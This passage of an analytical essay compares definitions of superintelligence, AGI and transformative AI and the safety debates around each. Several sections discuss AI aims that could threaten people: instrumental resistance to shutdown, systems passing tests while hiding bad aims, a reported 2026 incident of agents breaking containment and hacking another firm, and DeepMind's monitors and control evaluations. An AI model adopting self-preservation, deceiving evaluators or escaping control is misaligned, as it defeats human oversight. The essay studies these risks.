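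| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 | They can't foresee all its options |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its performance | Chess programs in about 2016 | It sees every opportunity they see |
| Strongly superhuman | Wins by a huge margin, or in ways experts don't understand | Go programs in 2017 | It may win even from a much worse position |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers programs from 2007 | They can rule out any stronger performance |

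"Efficient" is the least familiar of these grades. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Chess programs became efficient when the person's help no longer improved their play. A machine can reach the grades out of order. A program might astonish masters and still occasionally make moves they can see are wrong, which would make it strongly superhuman without being efficient. *Relative ability* advises against the phrase "human-level AI" because a machine is unlikely to have a human balance of strengths.

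### From great ability to catastrophe

The argument that superintelligence threatens human survival starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He holds that an agent, however intelligent it is, could have more or less any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess programs, which differ enormously in strength but all have the same aim. Bostrom's examples of final goals, counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible, are deliberately silly. He claims only that a machine's intelligence would not guarantee its kindness, not that a very intelligent machine would turn cruel.

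The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) also distinguish a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong version.

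The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals call for the same means. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a computer whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. More computing power and a secure supply of electricity would help it, and it couldn't play if somebody switched it off. Its designers would not have to give it a survival instinct, because staying in operation is useful for almost any purpose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This step assumes that the system pursues its goal persistently and looks far ahead, and people who expect AI to remain a tool can reject that assumption.

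People control the electricity and the off switch, so a system with these instrumental goals may have a reason to get people out of its way. A machine below the human level would lose a conflict with people, while a strongly superhuman one might win even if it started with far fewer resources. The chess comparison is weaker than it seems, because a master who starts without a queen can lose to a decent amateur, and humanity would start with all the armies, factories and power stations. The argument therefore works only if the gap in ability is large enough to overcome that handicap. Its supporters would answer that a clever enough system could acquire money and human helpers over the internet long before anyone noticed a conflict.

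If the machine did win, nobody might be left who was able to correct the mistake. Engineers usually learn from failure. After a bridge collapses, they build the next one differently. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that the first serious failure with superintelligence may leave no chance to try again. They compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

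### Why passing a test proves little

The definition matters most for testing. If a system becomes dangerous once it can beat its overseers, they can safely test only systems that can't yet beat them. Such a system might behave well because it shares their aims, or because it understands that it would lose.

Suppose evaluators think a system is equally likely to have good or bad aims. A system with good aims passes their test 99% of the time, and one with bad aims that knows about the test passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system's aims are good is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%, so the evaluators have learned almost nothing. If a system with bad aims passed only half the time, a pass would raise the probability to about 66%. Tests are thus more informative about weak systems, which are worse at hiding bad aims. But evaluators who rely on tests of a weak system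 have to assume that a more capable successor will have the same aims and won't find strategies that its predecessor missed.

In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat the ability of current systems to undermine control as an early warning of worse to come. They ask for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Someone who holds the superintelligence view can agree that failed tests are a warning and that better tests are needed, and still deny that passing them would be reassuring.

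In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti points to the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked into another company. The episode supports the claim that companies can't reliably contain even today's systems. It also fits the more optimistic side's expectation that people will survive serious failures and be able to study them. How many more failures people can learn from this way depends on how quickly AI passes through the grades near the top of the table.

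Bostrom's requirement that a system exceed humans in "virtually all domains" is stricter than the argument needs, because a system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and strategy could be very dangerous even if it wrote bad poetry. The abilities a system needs also depend on whom it faces. To escape from a laboratory, it only has to outwit the people who run it, but to stay free it has to outmatch everyone who tries to shut it down. Someone who waits for a machine that exceeds humanity at everything could therefore miss the point at which a system becomes hard to stop.

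### From theory to calls for a ban

If tests on weaker systems can't show that a superintelligence would be safe, its builders need another reason to trust it before they switch it on. MIRI looked for one in mathematics. It studied how an ideal agent would reason about itself and other agents, and how to design an agent that would let its operators change its goal or shut it down.

Predicting what a superintelligence would do might require knowing which decision theory it follows. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip-making AI in the power of a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger AI offers it a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses.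 The paperclip maker gives in under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed partly to deal with blackmail.

MIRI lost hope that this kind of work would be finished in time. In 2020 it announced that its main research effort of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The following year, Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a book for the general public. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, because companies train their models without knowing how to choose the goals that result. They call for a treaty requiring governments to monitor large collections of AI chips.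 MIRI's failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it supports a halt only if other researchers' methods will fail too, and many people who work on AI safety are less pessimistic.

A broader group has joined the call for a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, demands "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and kept under control, and strong public support for doing so. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former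 national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter that month, and a later listing on its website appears to show about 134,000.

The wording is loose enough for people with different views to sign. Russell, another signatory, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary published soon after the launch, interprets the statement as opposing any action that, under anything like present conditions, has a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, without committing signatories to a particular policy. Bengio and Russell also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, so they evidently see no conflict between supporting a prohibition and improving tests. For Yudkowsky,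 the condition of scientific consensus is much harder to meet, because if tests on less capable systems are weak evidence, the consensus would have to rest on the kind of theory that MIRI failed to produce.

The Statement has no legal force, but legislators have begun to propose binding bans. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, backs a British bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September 2026, and Miotti says more than 70 parliamentarians have called on the prime minister to adopt it. He thinks merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. That seems too strong, since a slowdown would give researchers more time to reach the consensus the Statement asks for, although the extra time would help little if they wasted it.

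On 23 September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence, and both are awkward. One covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which is close to many definitions of AGI and might already cover Astra. The other covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear, but no regulator could test for it directly without taking the risk the ban is meant to prevent.

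The word "superintelligence" is also losing its meaning in politics. On 29 September, six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* explains that the term in the accord refers broadly to AI, because President Trump prefers that name for the technology.

### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

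Müller and Cannon accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They object that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion drawn from combining them doesn't follow. Predictions that a superintelligence would escape human control concern general intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. Legg and Hutter's formula measures instrumental intelligence, since the tester supplies the rewards and the agent never questions them.

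Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the argument is about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to find it pointless. A mind far greater than ours should be able to do the same. Suppose instead that the argument is about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, an improved AlphaGo would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of these things couldn't also think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

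Häggström replies that the machine could have such thoughts without changing its goal. An AI built to make paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it would judge both goals by the only standard it has, which is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. The AI therefore has an instrumental reason to protect its final goal, and would give it up only in special cases such as the blackmail described above.

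He also answers the question about promises by saying that a mind can consider an idea without concluding that it is true, and that a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. To a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "better" means "wins more games", so it will judge that keeping promises is no better than breaking them. This is the weakest part of his reply, because people who praise promise-keeping aren't talking about Go. His discussion of the Ten Commandments is stronger. The machine could know that killing everyone would violate them, and not care.

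One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports him. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general is better at seeing what matters, but she rethinks the battle for the sake of a war she already wants to win. She can therefore be as flexible as they say without questioning her final goal.

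Häggström's reply would fail if three contested claims about ethics were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent who knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but he admits that assuming the AI has a stable goal comes close to assuming that the Tall Order is false. Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might turn human brains into something that enjoys more pleasure per kilogram.

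Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. If the Tall Order had a one-in-four chance of being true, and its truth would make AI completely safe, a 12% risk would fall to 9%. His own estimate of the risk over the next hundred years is roughly 10%.

The charge of equivocation therefore mostly fails, because a system can reason broadly enough to threaten humanity and still have no tendency to revise its final goal. The objection is stronger when applied to actual machines. Häggström's paperclip maker has one goal and knows exactly what it is, but he concedes that people may have no final goals at all. A machine trained on human writing might also lack clear final goals, and its aims might change as it reflected on them, as easily for the worse as for the better. Häggström also considers an intermediate possibility, that reflection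 leads to any of a limited number of stable goals. Safety researchers would then have to find out which of those goals are good and start the system near a good one.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a related complaint, that people defend orthogonality as a theoretical possibility and then treat it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. The complaint is fair, because Bostrom's thesis shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The probability of bad goals depends on how companies build their systems.

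*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence and values, and regards the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that a mind's goals are independent of its origins. But it does little to reassure people who fear superintelligence, because a machine that valued its own survival would have a reason to resist being switched off, even if it had no goal of making paperclips.

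## Strength as work automated: the transformative AI view

Bostrom and Yudkowsky measure a machine's strength by how it would fare in a contest with people. Others measure it by how much of people's work the machine could do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One can apply this definition without defining intelligence or finding out whether the machine has a mind. People who measure strength this way usually expect it to increase gradually, in systems much like today's, and their safety work reflects that expectation.

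### Jobs, wages and profits

The Charter doesn't say which humans a system must outperform. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that such definitions could refer to the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. The Charter also doesn't say when the work has to be valuable. If machines took over most bookkeeping, its price would fall and bookkeepers would move to work that machines did badly. Machines could take over one job after another and still not outperform humans at most of the work that was valuable at the time. OpenAI has also used a different definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which drops both the economic test and the requirement of autonomy.

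Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more concrete test. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once agents could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The weighting can make a large difference. Imagine an economy of six farm workers who earn $5,000 a year each and four office workers who earn $50,000 each. The office workers hold 40% of the jobs but earn 87% of the wages, so an AI that could do only office work would pass Mann's test but fail one that counted every job equally.

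Profit is a worse measure, because a company could reach a profit threshold with a popular product of modest ability, given enough years. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could declare AGI only after generating $100 billion in profits. Microsoft would then lose its claim on OpenAI's later work, so the threshold also gave both companies a financial interest in when AGI arrived.

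### Change on the scale of the industrial revolution

"Transformative AI" originally meant AI that would cause a larger change than automating half of all jobs. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which chose its causes partly by how many people a development would affect and how deeply.

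Readers tend to underestimate how much change he had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, his colleague Muehlhauser blames popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfed the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

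Because the short definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer one. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of human labour.
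- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Fixing the year at 2016 avoids the Charter's problem of a standard that changes over time, and the last description covers kinds of power that have little to do with employment. An AI could also qualify as transformative while lacking many human abilities, so Karnofsky considers the term looser than AGI or superintelligence. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would look like, and that "economically useful work", the basis of a rival definition, is also unclear.

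Five years later, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky focused on AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It might be a collection of systems, with some writing papers, some checking them for errors and others allocating the work. New ideas now depend on a limited supply of human minds, but PASTA could copy itself and find cheaper ways to make more copies. Those copies would produce more ideas, including ideas for better copies. PASTA would not need to be good at work outside science and technology. Karnofsky didn't specify in his definition how much faster progress would have to become.

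Karnofsky thought that PASTA might learn by trial and error, with rewards for results, and might develop aims its designers didn't notice. In one of his examples, a system rewarded whenever its work gives it control of more electric power starts to pursue electric power for its own sake. Someone can therefore measure strength by economic effect and still share Yudkowsky's fear of machines with aims of their own.

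### "Powerful AI" and a ladder of milestones

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him is "powerful AI", a term from his earlier essay about AI's benefits. A short commentary, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five properties of powerful AI: it is smarter than top humans in most domains, acts autonomously over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fortune (2026) reports that he thought it might arrive within one to two years, and that it could be the most serious national security threat in a century.

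His definition drops the economic threshold. It describes a kind of worker but doesn't specify how much work companies will give it. Like Bostrom's account of superintelligence, and unlike the Charter, it counts copies and speed as part of a system's power. But even a million Nobel-level chemists working at ten times human speed might have to wait for their experiments. According to the commentary, intelligence, long-range autonomy and coordination were all still significant obstacles in early 2026.

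The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones instead of a single threshold. A company reaches the first, the "automated coder", when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Later milestones are an AI that automates all of AI research, and then one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes superintelligence the highest milestone. The lower milestones measure one kind of work, while the upper ones return to the broad comparisons of the superintelligence view. One reader objected that "virtually all" is useless without a number, since "almost" the speed of light could mean 98% or 99%, and 99% is much harder to reach. The automated coder definition avoids this problem, though only the company could say for certain whether it would rather give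 up its engineers or the AI.

### The case for measuring effects

People care about strong AI mainly because of what it might do to the world, so it makes sense to define it by its effects. Karnofsky set aside whether a system would have human-like consciousness, because the answer wouldn't change how many people the system affected. This definition also avoids the arguments over whether to judge each new model by its average performance or its weakest domain, since the test is whether employers prefer the AI to a person.

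Work is automated in stages, so a definition based on automation can also provide early warnings that a definition mentioning only superintelligence does not. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments should rethink any plan that assumes AGI is far away if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or have substantially automated more than half of AI research. The researchers regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

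But the effects themselves come late. Nobody could have confirmed the industrial revolution in its first decade, and AI that meets Karnofsky's short definition would be similarly hard to confirm early. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and the gaps between them may be long. In the survey they cite, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The warning therefore has to come from tests of what AI could do, since economic statistics can confirm such tests but will usually lag behind them.

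### Learning from each generation

If strength rises by degrees, safety work on today's models is useful practice for work on stronger ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed using AI first to help people evaluate more complex models, and later to suggest new ideas for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The company said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years, and said that alignment researchers would also need AI help to make fast progress.

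OpenAI also treats releasing products as a way to learn, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says society has to contend with each level of AI, understand it and integrate it before the next. He traces the policy to GPT-2. The company had been nervous about releasing that model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a worry he now calls misplaced. This argument supports gradual release only for risks that show up on a small scale first. The same essay mentions models that might help someone create a new pathogen, and with those models the first serious harm to learn from could be a pandemic.

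Supporters of this approach can also favour slowing down. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project with suitable values if that project comes close to AGI first, typically when it has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman expects periods in which companies and governments must solve serious problems before going further. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observes that OpenAI's new principles focus less on a future AGI than on present questions of power, which fits the belief that AGI will not arrive at a single moment.

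Forecasts help people decide when to slow down, but they change quickly. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at at least 10%. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do with possible wars.

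### Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind would act on this outlook. The company plans for "Exceptional AGI", its new name for the Virtuoso level in Morris and colleagues' grid. An AI at this level performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on non-physical tasks. The standard is based on skill, not wages, but like the economic definitions, the plan is based on the expectation that AI will reach this level step by step.

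The plan sorts dangers by who or what is at fault, because that determines the remedy. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the AI to cause harm, for example to attack a power grid. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer didn't intend, such as giving wrong answers that stand up to scrutiny. In a mistake, the AI causes harm it didn't foresee, as when it overloads a power line without knowing the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems acting together, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

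Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they leave structural risks to new norms and institutions. A gradual loss of human influence as machines take over the economy would be a structural risk, so this is a large omission for anyone who worries about AI because of its effect on work. Shah and colleagues say that governance is at least as important as their technical plan.

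The company guards against misuse by testing whether a model has a dangerous ability and adding safeguards if it does. It can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, limit access to vetted users and protect the weights from theft. A red team then tries to break these defences. Because real attackers may put in more effort, the team gets advantages such as full knowledge of how the defences work.

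There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to have the right aims, which is difficult once its work is too advanced for people to judge. A person watching AlphaGo, for example, may not be able to tell a brilliant move from a blunder. One remedy is to have two copies of a model point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The company would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those. In the second line of defence, the company assumes that all this has failed and treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust. It limits the model's access and has a cheap monitor check everything the model does and pass suspicious cases to a more capable monitor.

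Five assumptions support these choices. Shah and colleagues discuss what would happen if the first proved false. The other entries in the last column follow from the work that each assumption supports.

| Assumption | Work it supports | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods remain dominant | Safeguards that fit the way companies now train models | If progress stalls, there is less need for the plan; if a new method wins, much of the plan no longer applies |
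| AI will not stop at the human level | Using AI to help oversee AI | Human overseers might cope by themselves |
| Timelines are uncertain, and 2030 is plausible | Measures that companies can apply at short notice | Slower theoretical research would have deserved more effort |
| AI may speed up its own development | Handing more safety research to AI | People would have more time to find and fix problems |
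| Progress is approximately continuous | Testing safeguards on each generation and deferring the problems of superintelligence | Untested problems could arrive together |

### What a sudden jump would break

Shah and colleagues use "approximate continuity" to mean that general ability won't improve sharply without a matching increase in computing power, data or research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI systems were doing most of the research. The plan can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For instance, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be too poor at planning to carry out a major attack.

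Shah and colleagues' evidence is reasonably good for broad measures. One study they cite found that scores on collections of tests were predictable to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold. Single tasks are less predictable, but they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% in one step, and two of these followed roughly tenfold increases in computing power. Some apparent jumps also come from how researchers score tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of its attempts. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Smooth improvement at each step can therefore produce a sharp rise in finished tasks. Shah and colleagues concede that this is only partly reassuring, because people often care about the finished task. The same is true for attackers,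 who need the whole attack to work.

GPT-6 Astra is a newer test of the assumption. Its gain of about 55 points over its predecessor on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 is bigger than most of the jumps that Shah and colleagues found, and the benchmark tests a broad skill, learning in unfamiliar situations. The gain doesn't refute them, since OpenAI may have put far more computing power and research into Astra. But they had cited an earlier ARC test to support their view that AI still lagged well behind people at this kind of learning, and so they deferred work on "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it learns on the job. They also said companies should watch for progress at such learning, and by that standard goal drift now deserves attention.

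If a large jump did occur, several parts of the plan would fail at once. Developers would have had no intermediate model to find their errors on. An argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm could suddenly become false. AI overseers might also be outclassed, since Shah and colleagues expect their methods to work on systems moderately stronger than the overseer, but perhaps not on a superintelligence. Access limits and monitoring would still help, but only against attacks that someone had foreseen.

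Yudkowsky's objection to trusting tests on weak systems holds even if ability rises smoothly, because a model's behaviour could still change suddenly once it expected to win. Google DeepMind's best answer is the second line of defence, the safeguards tested in a "control evaluation". Testers make the model try to cause harm and see whether the safeguards stop it. The result doesn't depend on the model having good intentions, but it is only reliable if the testers draw out everything the model can do.

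Shah and colleagues hope to reach superintelligence by bootstrapping, with each aligned system helping to align the next. Only the first line of defence makes this possible. Access limits may stop an untrustworthy model from stealing its own weights, but they can't make it do its best at research where people would struggle to spot errors.

### Ability without autonomy, and danger without sales

An AI could pass an economic test without being autonomous. In a firm where AI did all the drafting, translating and coding, a manager could still choose every task and approve every result. If other firms copied this arrangement, millions of people might lose their jobs, but the AI would have no plans of its own to escape anyone's control. Sarma and colleagues accept this consequence, since their definition of AGI stresses measurable performance and leaves out "autonomous goal-pursuit". The Charter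 excludes such a system by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous", though it doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough. Firms have a reason to make systems more autonomous, because a system that needs constant supervision saves less money. This incentive weakens the distinction between passing the economic test and being autonomous, although a system that works alone for a week still needn't have aims that outlast the job.

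The opposite case is a dangerous system that nobody sells. A government might build an AI for cyber attack, or a company might keep its strongest model for its own researchers, and neither would appear in figures for sales or wages. This is a serious flaw in Mann's hiring test and a decisive one in the profit threshold. Karnofsky's definition handles such systems better because its first two descriptions cover what AI could do, whether or not anyone employs it, and the last includes weapons. The AI Futures Project's first rung also concerns work inside a company, but outsiders would have trouble seeing that work, and Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may be reluctant to share such measurements while competitors and regulators are watching.

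Even Karnofsky's definition could miss a system that helped a small group make a pathogen but was mediocre at everything else. Such a system might lead to many deaths without automating a single profession or changing civilisation as the industrial revolution did. Shah and colleagues say that severe harm does not become possible at any single level of general capability, because different harms require different abilities. They therefore propose testing for dangerous abilities separately, whatever the model's overall capability.

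## Strength as the ability to learn new things: the dispute over whether current systems are general

Tests for dangerous abilities and tests of economic value both measure what a system can do when tested. Some researchers care more about how it handles unfamiliar situations. They define general intelligence as flexible, reliable learning in such situations, and consider high scores on familiar tasks poor evidence of it. Chollet designed his puzzles with this idea in mind. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two of the best-known sceptics about current AI, hold versions of this view. LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs. Both men deny that large language models are a route to general intelligence, but they draw opposite conclusions about how worried people should be. Their opponents think the models have been general for years.

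### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls "AGI" a misnomer because even human intelligence is quite specialised. He prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with a program that isn't especially hard to write. People are good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and they can specialise further within that range.

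Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. The definition measures how quickly a system learns. A system that can't translate Portuguese today could therefore qualify if it learned quickly enough, while one with many built-in skills might not if it learned slowly. They don't specify what makes a task useful, so two people using the definition could disagree about which tasks a system must be able to learn.

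Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do with unlimited time, memory and data, while LeCun is describing what it can do with the amounts people actually have.

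LeCun's side also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method works best on every problem. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and must predict the third. There are eight possible strings, and any rule will be right on exactly four of them. But if most of the strings it gets are like 000 and 111, a program that repeats the second digit will usually be right. The theorem rules out a machine that excels at every conceivable problem, but one machine could still excel at most of the problems people care about, because those have a lot of structure in common.

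Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument when they turn to limited resources. They expect a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist if computing power is limited. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. However, they allow that a broad system might keep up if it developed specialised parts internally. This makes the prediction hard to test, because a sceptic can claim that any general system that beats a specialist must have developed such parts.

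### Why the sceptics distrust language models

In an October 2025 keynote reported by R&D World, Marcus called large language models "deeply flawed imitators". His main complaint, which he says he first made in 1998, is that such systems often fail on material unlike their training data. He gave examples of models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or drew five hands when asked for three. Such examples date quickly, but his broader claim is more durable. He argues that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. He therefore wants hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He too admires AlphaFold, and suggested that "maybe we don't need AGI right now".

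LeCun puts more weight on what text leaves out. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* gives his calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at about three bytes each, for a total of somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in as much raw data through sight as the model has from nearly all public text.

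The comparison relies on bytes, which are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes of visual data and learns almost nothing. People blind from birth also grow up intelligent, although touch and movement teach them about the physical world in ways that text may not.

LeCun also argues that long answers are likely to go wrong. If a model has a fixed chance $e$ of making an error at each token, and can never recover, its chance of producing $n$ correct tokens is $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at 1%, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. The formula is correct, but current systems don't seem to fit its assumptions. Business Standard reports that Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and spent about 40 minutes on each. A system that could never recover from an error would rarely complete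 such long tasks.

In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) asks whether the people making claims about AGI understand intelligence. She observes that companies and governments are basing important decisions on a term that may have no coherent meaning. She found that many AI practitioners have starkly different ideas about intelligence from researchers who study human and animal minds. Her essay appeared two and a half years before Astra, so it does not assess that model, but it drew attention to the narrowing of AGI to "cognitive tasks", which became important in the arguments of 2026.

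### The claim that general AI already exists

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, citing the breadth of existing systems' abilities. Agüera y Arcas has since described language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains the means to do everything else. Musser notes that people don't work this way, since someone with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between linguistic and other abilities, and that they can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

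If mastering language were enough, as he claims, models that had mastered it should also have learned unfamiliar games easily. Yet in the spring of 2026 the best of them scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on such games. Either language wasn't enough, or the test conditions kept the models from showing an ability they already had.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, made a more careful case in Nature in February 2026. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, the four look for breadth across many domains and for depth, meaning strong performance within them. They deny that general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

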